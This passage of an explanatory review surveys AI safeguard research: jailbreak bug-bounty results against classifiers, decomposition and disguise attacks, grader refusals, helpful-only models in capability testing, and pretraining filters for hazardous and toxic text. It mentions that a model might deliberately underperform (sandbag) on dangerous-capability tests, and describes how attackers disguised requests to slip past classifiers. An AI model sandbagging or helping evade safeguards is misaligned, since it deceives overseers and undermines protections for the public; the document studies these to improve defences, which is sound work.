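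In the strongest reports, participants mostly took advantage of the scoring. They submitted long, rambling answers. They also reworded questions to look innocent, then received credit for answers that shared some technical background with the rubric. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those from helpful-only models. If so, the scoring counted too many successes, and the classifiers did better than the results suggest.

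Other features of the bounty may have made the defence look stronger. Participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of the helpful-only model's answer, so they had little reason to keep improving an attack after that. The early classifiers were also too strict for a commercial product.

To illustrate what partial success might mean, Sharma and colleagues modelled making a weapon as a series of steps. They took the best participant's six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and partial information otherwise. In a simpler version, where partial information is useless, the chance of detailed answers for all ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. Real attackers might find one method that works on most of them, which is why the bounty asked for a universal jailbreak.

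### Why most attacks failed on an unguarded model

Sharma and colleagues later sent a random tenth of the bounty prompts to several versions of the system. They counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of a direct answer from the helpful-only model. The last column of the table shows each success rate divided by the helpful-only model's rate.

| System answering the prompts | Success rate | Relative to the helpful-only model |
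|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% | 88% |
| Trained model with an input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| Trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

The model in the first row failed to give a sufficiently harmful answer 84% of the time, even though it had no training to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. In the bread example, someone might ask how yeast affects a wet mixture of starch and protein. A model with no safeguards would answer fully, but the answer might leave out loaves and ovens and score only one or two points.

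Disguises can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks that broke up a request and asked for a disguised answer. Anthropic tried both on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from its usual 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attack that gets past every safeguard may therefore still produce a poor answer.

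The helpful-only model works as a control here, like a placebo group in a drug trial. About 16% of the prompts worked on it, so about 84% would have failed without any defence. The full system cut the success rate from 16% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 97%. Without the control, a reader might conclude that the defences stopped 99.5% of attacks.

The participants had designed their prompts to avoid looking harmful, so they had little reason to send the plain requests that a trained model refuses most reliably. The small gap between 16% and 14% therefore doesn't show that harmlessness training is nearly useless.

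These results fit the 86% success rate in Anthropic's later automated test, which included only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model. In the bounty sample, attacks succeeded 88% as often on the trained model as on the helpful-only one. The two tests used different questions and pass marks, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, both suggest that before Anthropic added classifiers, attacks that worked on a helpful-only model usually worked on the trained one too.

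### When the grader refuses

In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, a Claude model graded submissions by comparing the guarded chatbot's answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. The grader therefore had to read two answers about chemical weapons, at least one of them harmful. It refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes.

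These effects are small, and Anthropic's figures for the fourth question suggest they may be even smaller. The grader refused 10% of submissions to that question. Anthropic estimates that only about 1% of those refused would have passed with a helpful-only grader and extra steps for decoding disguised answers, or roughly one in every thousand submissions to the question. Some of that difference may come from the extra decoding rather than the change of grader.

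The grader also doesn't seem to have refused mainly when an attack had succeeded. If it had, many more of the refused submissions would have passed on a second attempt. It may have been responding to the subject of the question or to the harmful reference answer it was given every time.

In most of the affected cases, participants ran the grader again. A rare error can still matter in a contest that only four people completed, though an error rate of 0.26% would hardly be noticeable in an estimate of average success rates. Anthropic regraded the submissions of two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

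The result may not apply to other graders. GPT-5 refused far more often in the moderation study *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, though on a different task. A developer can easily measure a grader's refusal rate and send only the refused items to a helpful-only model, so using a helpful-only model for grading seems more convenient than necessary.

### Measuring what a model can do

Refusals cause much more trouble in tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer wants to know what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Suppose a model could correctly answer 70 of 100 questions about picking locks but refuses 60 of the 100 at random. It would get about 28 right. A developer who took this as a measure of its knowledge would badly underestimate what a successful jailbreak could reveal.

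A refusal is useful evidence about the released product, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks an ability or is declining to use it. In the earlier influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic could rule out the ability only because it also tested a helpful-only version. It also used a helpful-only version in the same kind of evaluation for Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026.

Developers can also turn off safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports tests of both versions, which have the same weights. The company tested Fable 5 to see what ordinary users would experience and Mythos 5 to see what the model itself could do.

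The choice of model made a large difference in cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Testing only Fable 5 would have mostly measured the older model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the new model's cyber capabilities and, separately, how well its safeguards held up.

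Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model, though. It went through Anthropic's usual assistant training, and the company found that it handled prompts covered by its usage policy much like earlier Claude models. With the classifiers removed, requests are no longer blocked, but the model may still refuse some itself. Its test scores could therefore be lower than those of a version trained not to refuse.

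This could matter most when a result is close to a threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When the judgement is this close, even a few refusals or low-effort answers might affect the conclusion.

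A model can also do badly on a test without refusing if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. It might do this if it recognises a test of dangerous skills. Training a model not to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will try its best. In the system card's section on sandbagging, Anthropic includes results from an automated audit of a helpful-only version's behaviour. The audit helps developers who rely on helpful-only scores check whether that version behaves normally during tests.

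### What a helpful-only model can't measure

Helpful-only training removes refusals, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. If a developer filtered weapons science out of the pretraining data and then trained a helpful-only version, the model would answer questions about weapons but lack the knowledge to answer them well. Its low score on a weapons evaluation would fairly measure the filtered model's knowledge but understate what an unfiltered model could reveal.

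The same problem would affect the rubric. If a developer had removed baking from the corpus, the helpful-only model's five answers about sourdough might produce a rubric with only four topics, such as using flour and heating an oven. If the answers covered three of these on average, the pass mark in the bug bounty would be two. A guarded chatbot could pass by mentioning flour and ovens. A professional baker's recipe could score no more than four points, because the rubric would omit its most useful details.

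Such a rubric might therefore count trivial answers as successful attacks, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. It would also fail to show how serious the worst leaks were, since a complete recipe and a few general remarks could get similar scores.

This can matter even if the guarded model has the same gaps, because users can supply the missing information in the prompt, as O'Brien's team did. The guarded model's answers could then contain details that the helpful-only model never learned. A company might also want to use the same classifiers to guard an unfiltered model.

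To avoid this, a developer could ask experts to write the reference answers, or get them from an unfiltered helpful-only model, which it would have to keep secure. Either source should know at least as much as the most knowledgeable model under test, including whatever that model can learn from its users.

Attack-writing has a similar limit, since a model may miss problems that it doesn't share with its target. Perez and colleagues used Gopher both to write the attacks and as the basis of the chatbot being attacked, and they expected this to help because the two would have many problems in common. In one case, the attacker asked for the email address of a specific organisation or person, and the chatbot had memorised the address. An attacker trained on different text might never have produced the name.

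Perez and colleagues treat a run without failures as evidence only about the kinds of questions the attacker asked. A filtered model writing those questions might leave out the specialised subjects on which an unfiltered chatbot could do the most harm.

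## Do pretraining filters themselves depend on models that know harmful content?

To keep a model from learning hazardous material, a developer first has to find that material in the training corpus. O'Brien's team searched about 410 million documents in their main corpus alone. A person reading one a minute without a break would need about 780 years, so software has to do the searching. If that software must understand a subject to find text about it, developers need harm-fluent models even to build models that aren't harm-fluent. For filtering, harm-fluency mostly means recognising harmful text, though one team also used a model that would write it.

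### Anthropic's detectors

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding information about CBRN weapons in pretraining data at Anthropic. Each detector scores documents, and the developer removes those above a threshold.

| Detector | How it judges a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
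| Prompted classifier | Follows a written constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Canary model | Compares how well two models predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Word-pair statistics | Weighs pairs of neighbouring words | A tiny classifier, far cheaper than the small language model |
| List of names | Measures how densely hazardous names occur | Simple text matching, the cheapest option |

The canary method relies on the fact that a model predicts familiar kinds of text more easily. The developer fine-tunes a copy of a base model on harmful documents, and this copy becomes the canary. Both models then process each document in the corpus. If the canary predicts a document much better than the base model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. The comparison can be written as:

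score = average loss under the base model − average loss under the canary

The loss for each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the base model typically gives each token in a document on nerve agents a probability of 1 in 20, and the canary gives it 1 in 8, the score is log(20) − log(8), or about 0.9. Both models easily predict a standard copyright notice, so its score is near zero.

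Chen and colleagues also made a canary without fine-tuning, by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a helpful-only model. They don't explain why they used a helpful-only model, but an assistant with harmlessness training might predict a refusal next instead of more harmful text.

Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, had tried a simpler version of this idea on adult and harmful web pages, after ordinary classifiers failed. One classifier had an F1 of 91% on tweets but flagged 79% of a gigabyte of web pages as harmful. They trained a small model of short word sequences on 23,702 pages labelled as adult, and flagged any page that the model predicted well. It processed a gigabyte in about 50 seconds and flagged a more believable 1% of pages. It caught all 28 pages already labelled as adult in a file that had supplied some of its training pages, but only 4 of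 31 in a file that had supplied none. Jansen and colleagues suspect that the harmful pages in the two files were very different, which a model based only on short word sequences can't easily handle.

### Testing the detectors

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A helpful-only version of the same model produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary assistant might have refused some of the WMDP questions.

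The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The canaries did worse than both, even though they ran on the larger model and had harmful documents to learn from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small classifier. They also tried using the list of names alongside the small classifier and using the prompted classifier as a second step.

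The list brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most documents containing the names. The prompted classifier made the filter worse, even though it had the best test score. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the generated answers in the test, and that a prompt may convey a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do. If the second step could clear documents that the first had flagged, its mistakes would also have put hazardous text back into the corpus. Such mistakes could make a filter useless, but they wouldn't raise hazardous knowledge above the level from unfiltered data, so part of the increase may be noise.

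The team therefore used the small classifier alone. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the relative reduction is:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

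The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so the margins of error greatly affect the estimated reduction, which ranges from 25% to 41% when both margins are taken to their extremes. The filtered model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy.

The source of the remaining 5.8 points is unclear. The classifier may have missed some documents, or the model may have worked out answers from ordinary science or picked up clues in the wording. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

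### A keyword list and a small classifier

O'Brien's team started with examples experts had already chosen. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. The first set is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and isn't meant to be dangerous itself.

The team gave 15,231 of the threat-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a large model that Meta had released publicly, and asked it to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The same model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

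A simple program looks for these terms in every document. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the corpus. In the full version of the filter, the rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter encoder that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, which look different from web pages. To make the classifier less dependent on that style, the team used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents and a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

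The whole procedure used 0.83% as much computing power as training the final model. About two thirds of that went to the large Llama model's preparatory work, and less than a third to scanning the corpus with ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't need a large language model during the main filtering run.

Their two main filters used even less machine learning than this. Both relied only on the keyword list for the 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and one added ModernBERT for a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The team tested the resulting models on 868 biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. Accuracy fell from 43.2% without filtering to 34.7% with the keyword list throughout, and to 33.9% with the classifier in the final stage. A developer with a good keyword list can therefore get most of this reduction from simple text matching.

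The list is imprecise, though. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of useful science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keyword rules can't separate hazardous from benign knowledge in such fields, because both use the same vocabulary and concepts. O'Brien's team could tolerate the mistakes because losing 8% to 9% of documents caused only a slight drop on MMLU, but a developer who wants a model to be good at virology could not tolerate them as easily.

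### Copying a large model's labels

Developers without a collection of expert-chosen papers can train a small model on ordinary web pages labelled by a large model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used the classifier to filter 600 billion tokens.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at Microsoft in more detail. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to label three million web pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm, such as hate and self-harm. "Topical" covers pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as advice on preventing suicide. The researchers used roughly 250,000 of the labelled pages to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters.

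Two experts labelled 491 pages to test the prompt. Its F1 for toxic pages was 0.83 with GPT-4o, 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with the open model Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect how much each model knows about harm. Still, a developer can't assume a prompt will work with a different labelling model.

HarmFormer's F1 of 0.85 measures how closely this small model agrees with GPT-4o, which labelled the test pages, so it isn't comparable to GPT-4o's own slightly lower score. Both models make errors on news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them, and the researchers attribute some of HarmFormer's errors to confusion in GPT-4o's labels. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, which was labelled outside the project, GPT-4o with the team's prompt scored 0.80 and HarmFormer scored 0.73. HarmFormer is good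 enough to scan a corpus, but it seems to lack some of GPT-4o's ability to judge unfamiliar text.

### Labelling single tokens

A harmless document can contain one hazardous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or remove the entire document. Rathi and Radford avoided this in their experiment with medical text by filtering individual tokens. They needed to know which tokens were medical, and labeling millions of them by hand would be impractical.

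The labels came from applying a sparse autoencoder to a language model's activations. When a model processes a token, its activations form a long list of numbers in which many ideas are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild this list from a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as health information or drug research.

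Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the open model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the descriptions as medical or not. Discarding unreliable descriptions left about 600 medical features.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above average). The researchers then added any neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until there were no more to add. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify first, and "the" and then "insert" could be added.

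Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. They built it from two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computers depending on the words before and after it. A linear probe on the two models' combined activations produces the classification. The largest version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large.

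This work is also a rare test of whether a scanner benefits from training on more text about its subject. Rathi and Radford retrained the smallest version on a corpus in which half the tokens came from medical papers. Its F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the other. Making the models larger helped more. But the original corpus of educational web pages already contained plenty of medical text, so the comparison can't show how a scanner trained without any would perform.

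The accuracy of the labels matters too. When the researchers deliberately added errors to an accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. However, classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier could also outperform the much weaker one that had labelled its training data, though this didn't work for document classifiers.

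### Where the knowledge is needed

In these projects, large models or experts help define the target, label examples and test the result, while something much smaller scans the corpus.

| Project | Defining and labelling | Scanning | Testing the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A constitution and labelled examples | A small language model | Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including a helpful-only version |
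| O'Brien and colleagues | Expert-chosen papers and Llama 3.3 70B | A keyword list, sometimes followed by ModernBERT-Large | Held-out papers and web pages labelled by Llama |
| Mendu and colleagues | A written prompt for GPT-4o | HarmFormer | Two experts for the prompt, GPT-4o's labels for HarmFormer |
| Rathi and Radford | Features from Gemma 2 9B, sorted by Claude models | A probe on two small language models | Tokens labelled in the same way |

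Only Anthropic's project needed a model willing to write about weapons, for one of its canaries and for its test documents. The other teams worked on milder subjects and used ordinary released models, mainly to read and label text. A model that will pick out terms from published virology papers might refuse to do the same with a manual for making a weapon.

Rathi and Radford point out that their labelling models were far more capable than the models they were training. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, so it has less of this advantage, and would have even less if it had also filtered its earlier models.

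### Could a developer with only filtered models build the next filter?

None of these teams tried this, so any answer is an inference. For a subject that experts have already documented, the developer could probably do it. It would still have its written definition, its keyword list, its old classifier and the documents that classifier had removed, which could be used as training examples for the next one. A filtered model might be an adequate starting point for the scanner, since Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others.

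Developers can also use the removed documents to make a model harder to retrain on the filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents from a corpus and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to bring their largest model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The method still needs a classifier to choose the documents, and the developer has to store the text that the model is meant not to learn.

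The developer could also fine-tune a filtered base model on the removed documents to make a canary. But the canary would then have learned some of the hazardous material, so the developer would no longer have only filtered models.

Testing the new filter would be harder, because a filtered helpful-only model would write poor test documents, just as it would write poor reference answers for a rubric. A classifier that caught those documents might still miss a competent one on the same subject. Borrowing another company's unfiltered model would only shift the dependence to that model.

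New hazards would be the hardest to filter. A dangerous technique published next year would not be on the old keyword list or among the removed documents, and a filtered model might not know enough to recognize the danger. Someone with the relevant expertise would have to notice it first.

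## Does removing toxic text from pretraining weaken toxicity detection?

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data partly to make the model more useful for classifying hate speech. A model that has read little abuse may not recognise it, and a moderation model built on it would have the same weakness. Experiments with small models mostly support Meta's reasoning, though detection gets only slightly worse unless the filtering is heavy. It is less clear how far these results apply to today's guard models.

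### What developers take out

Toxicity filters were common before Llama 2, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists several. For T5, Google dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. DeepMind used the SafeSearch filter for Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google used classifiers called safety discriminators for its chatbot model LaMDA. Nearly all developers also filter for quality, often with a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia articles or books.

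A severe quality filter can change how much toxic text a model is trained on, even if nobody designed it to. Reflection AI's description of the safety filter for Beam, a recent model, doesn't mention hate speech, and other steps removed far more of the model's web text. After removing near-duplicates, the team had about 47 trillion tokens of English web pages, which its quality filters cut to 6.7 trillion, or 14%. The team tested its quality classifiers on hard cases that included well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably to check that the classifiers wouldn't mistake an unpleasant subject for bad writing.

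### Five thresholds and four tests

Longpre's team pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the training data at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They then removed documents scoring above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 for the lightest filter to 0.3 for the heaviest, and trained a model on the rest. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

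To measure toxicity detection, the team fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from one of three datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies. ToxiGen is the collection of GPT-3 statements about minority groups described earlier. DynaHate contains hate speech and harmless text, gathered in successive rounds to be hard for classifiers. The team tested on the third and fourth rounds.

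The table gives the AUC on each test for models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The last column gives the change in toxic writing. To measure this, the team had each model continue a set of prompts without fine-tuning, then scored the continuations with Perspective.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Change in toxic writing |
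|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.857 | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.842 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.877 | 0.834 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.839 | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.828 | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.819 | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.821 | 0.756 | −52.1% |

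Filtering reduced the amount of toxic text the models wrote. With harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 41.8% without a filter to 19.8% with the heaviest filter. But toxicity detection got worse as the filter got heavier. The average AUC over the four tests fell from 0.889 without a filter to 0.873 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.843 at the 0.3 threshold.

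Most of the damage from the heaviest filter was on DynaHate. In the dataset's fourth round, the unfiltered model ranked a harmless text above a hateful one in 15.8% of pairs, while the heavily filtered model did so in 24.4%, about 50% more often. On ToxiGen, the same filter lowered the score by less than 0.01, possibly because fine-tuning on thousands of similar machine-written statements teaches a model most of what it needs for that dataset. DynaHate was built to defeat classifiers, so it may depend more on what the model learned in pretraining.

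Small differences in the table may be noise. Longpre's team trained one model per setting, and the paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model. On Social Bias Frames, the two scores (0.912 and 0.931) differ by nearly as much as the inverse filter's gain on that test. The two sets' averages over the four tests are almost the same (0.889 and 0.888), so averages are safer to compare than single scores.

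The overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison because it also appeared in a second corpus, the Pile, which combines web pages with books, scientific papers, computer code and other sources. Average detection fell by 0.5% with the lightest filter and 2.7% with the heaviest, worsening slightly at each step between. The heaviest filter lowered detection about half as much as it did on C4, although it removed nearly the same share of the text.

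With the heaviest filter on C4, the average score also fell by 2.7% on a large set of question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models had a smaller training dataset, which could explain the drop. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, so filtering reduced the variety of the text they trained on, not the total amount.

Losing data alone can't explain the weaker detection. A quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised average detection by 1.8%, so it matters which documents a developer removes. That filter also increased toxic writing by 9.6%, even though it was meant to select good prose. The team found that toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than mild ones, so a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove toxicity.

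### Why removing the mildest text helped

The model trained with the inverse filter beat the other toxicity-filtered models on every detection test, probably because a larger share of its training text was toxic. Longpre's team therefore recommends this filter to developers who care about detection.

However, the shift in proportions was small. Documents scoring above 0.9 made up about 5.1% of C4, and about 5.5% after the inverse filter removed the least toxic 8% of the corpus. Such a small change is unlikely to have improved detection much by itself.

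The mildest documents may also have been poor training material. Without them, the average question-answering score rose by 1.7%, with larger gains on questions about books (3.8%) and academic subjects (4.9%). If the inverse filter mostly removed bland or repetitive pages, it could have improved the model at many tasks, including toxicity detection. The quality filter that kept 46% of C4 did about as well as the inverse filter on all four detection tests, which fits this explanation. But toxic writing rose by 15.6%, so the model seems to have learned something specific to toxic text. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Doing so would require adding toxic text without removing anything else.

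### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, to the standard version of C4, from which its makers had already removed pages with obscene words. They raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 text the same, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. At each step they trained two 1-billion-parameter models with different random starting points.

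They expected the added posts to help because of the way a model stores concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so it has to let some of them overlap. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction, which can be written as a vector v of length 1. Li's team defines the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept j:

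entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. For example, if the toxicity direction had an overlap of 0.8 with the slang direction, pushing a model's activations one unit away from toxicity would also push them 0.8 units away from slang. Harmless slang would also raise the score of a classifier that uses the toxicity direction.

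The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to learn twelve patterns in four dimensions. The average entanglement in a model of this size can't be lower than √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43. They made some patterns rare in the training data, and these became more entangled than the others. As the rare patterns became more common, their entanglement dropped towards the average of around 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on a clean corpus sees too little toxicity to learn a separate direction for it.

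Results from the larger models support the same conclusion. Detection on ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, while general knowledge improved with a moderate amount. The team also trained a linear probe on each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, though the best heads improved more noticeably. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

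Even so, the benefit may have come from something other than toxicity. The model with the most 4chan text trained on 28% more text in total, and forum posts are more informal and conversational than much of C4. Polite chat from another forum might have brought some of the same benefit.

### Easier to find, easier to suppress

The main result of Li and colleagues concerns making a model less toxic through inference-time intervention, or steering. As the model writes, this method adjusts the activations of the 30 attention heads that best separate toxic from harmless text, shifting them away from the toxic side. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan text at three strengths of steering. Toxicity scores from Perspective, on a scale of 0 to 100, are for the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic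 continuations. The last column shows average loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means steering has done more damage to the model's general ability.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
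| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model. The fairest comparison is between results with similar loss, because strong steering damages the 4chan model more than the clean one. On ToxiGen prompts, weak steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached 19.8 only with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean one, at a slightly lower loss.

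The steered models were least toxic with about 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, their toxicity rose again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li's team says developers would have to experiment to find the best proportion for their own models.

Including 4chan data in pretraining helped other ways of making a model polite by different amounts. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, toxicity on ToxiGen prompts was nearly the same, at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 4chan model.

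The effect on jailbreaks is less certain. Li's team ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and more than 80% against the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

The steering results bear on detection because steering a model away from toxicity and detecting toxicity with a linear probe both require the model to represent toxicity distinctly. But steering improved far more than the probes' average accuracy did. The steering results are good evidence that some toxic text in pretraining makes a small model easier to control, but weaker evidence that it produces a much better classifier.

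### Novels and minority dialects

A toxicity filter removes whatever its classifier scores highly, which can include text that isn't hate speech. The Perspective classifier was trained on online forum comments that people had labeled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. When Longpre's team applied it to the Pile, books scored as the most toxic source, because novels contain strong language and erotic scenes. Books also had some of the highest quality scores.

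The team tested the value of such sources by leaving out one at a time. Removing ordinary web pages, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, or books weakened detection most, by 1.9%, 1.5% and 1.3% respectively. Books made up only about 7% of the Pile. Leaving out a small group of sources that included chat logs and film subtitles made no real difference. Some of what a model knows about abuse may therefore come from fiction, where an insult appears with a speaker, a target and a reaction. A filter that removes novels for their swearing would also remove that context.

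Word lists are even cruder. The list used for the original C4 removes any page that contains a listed word, even if the writer is quoting it or objecting to it. In Longpre's tests, this list removed 21% of the corpus, reduced average detection by 1.8% and cut the model's toxic writing by 26%. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removed slightly more text and reduced detection by the same amount, but cut toxic writing by 35%.

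Filters also affect some groups of people more than others. Longpre's review cites Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that C4 after filtering had little English text from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria, and advised against filtering for this reason. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found that the same corpus still contained plenty of hate speech and explicit material, and recommended stronger filters. These findings are compatible because a filter can miss much hateful text while removing harmless pages that contain flagged words. Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) found that methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, can make models worse at handling text from underrepresented groups.

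In moderation, these gaps could cause false alarms as well as missed abuse. If the filter removed most pages where members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves, the model would know the word mainly from other people's attacks or from labelled examples in its fine-tuning data. Longpre's scores don't separate false alarms by group, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

### Rewriting and tagging

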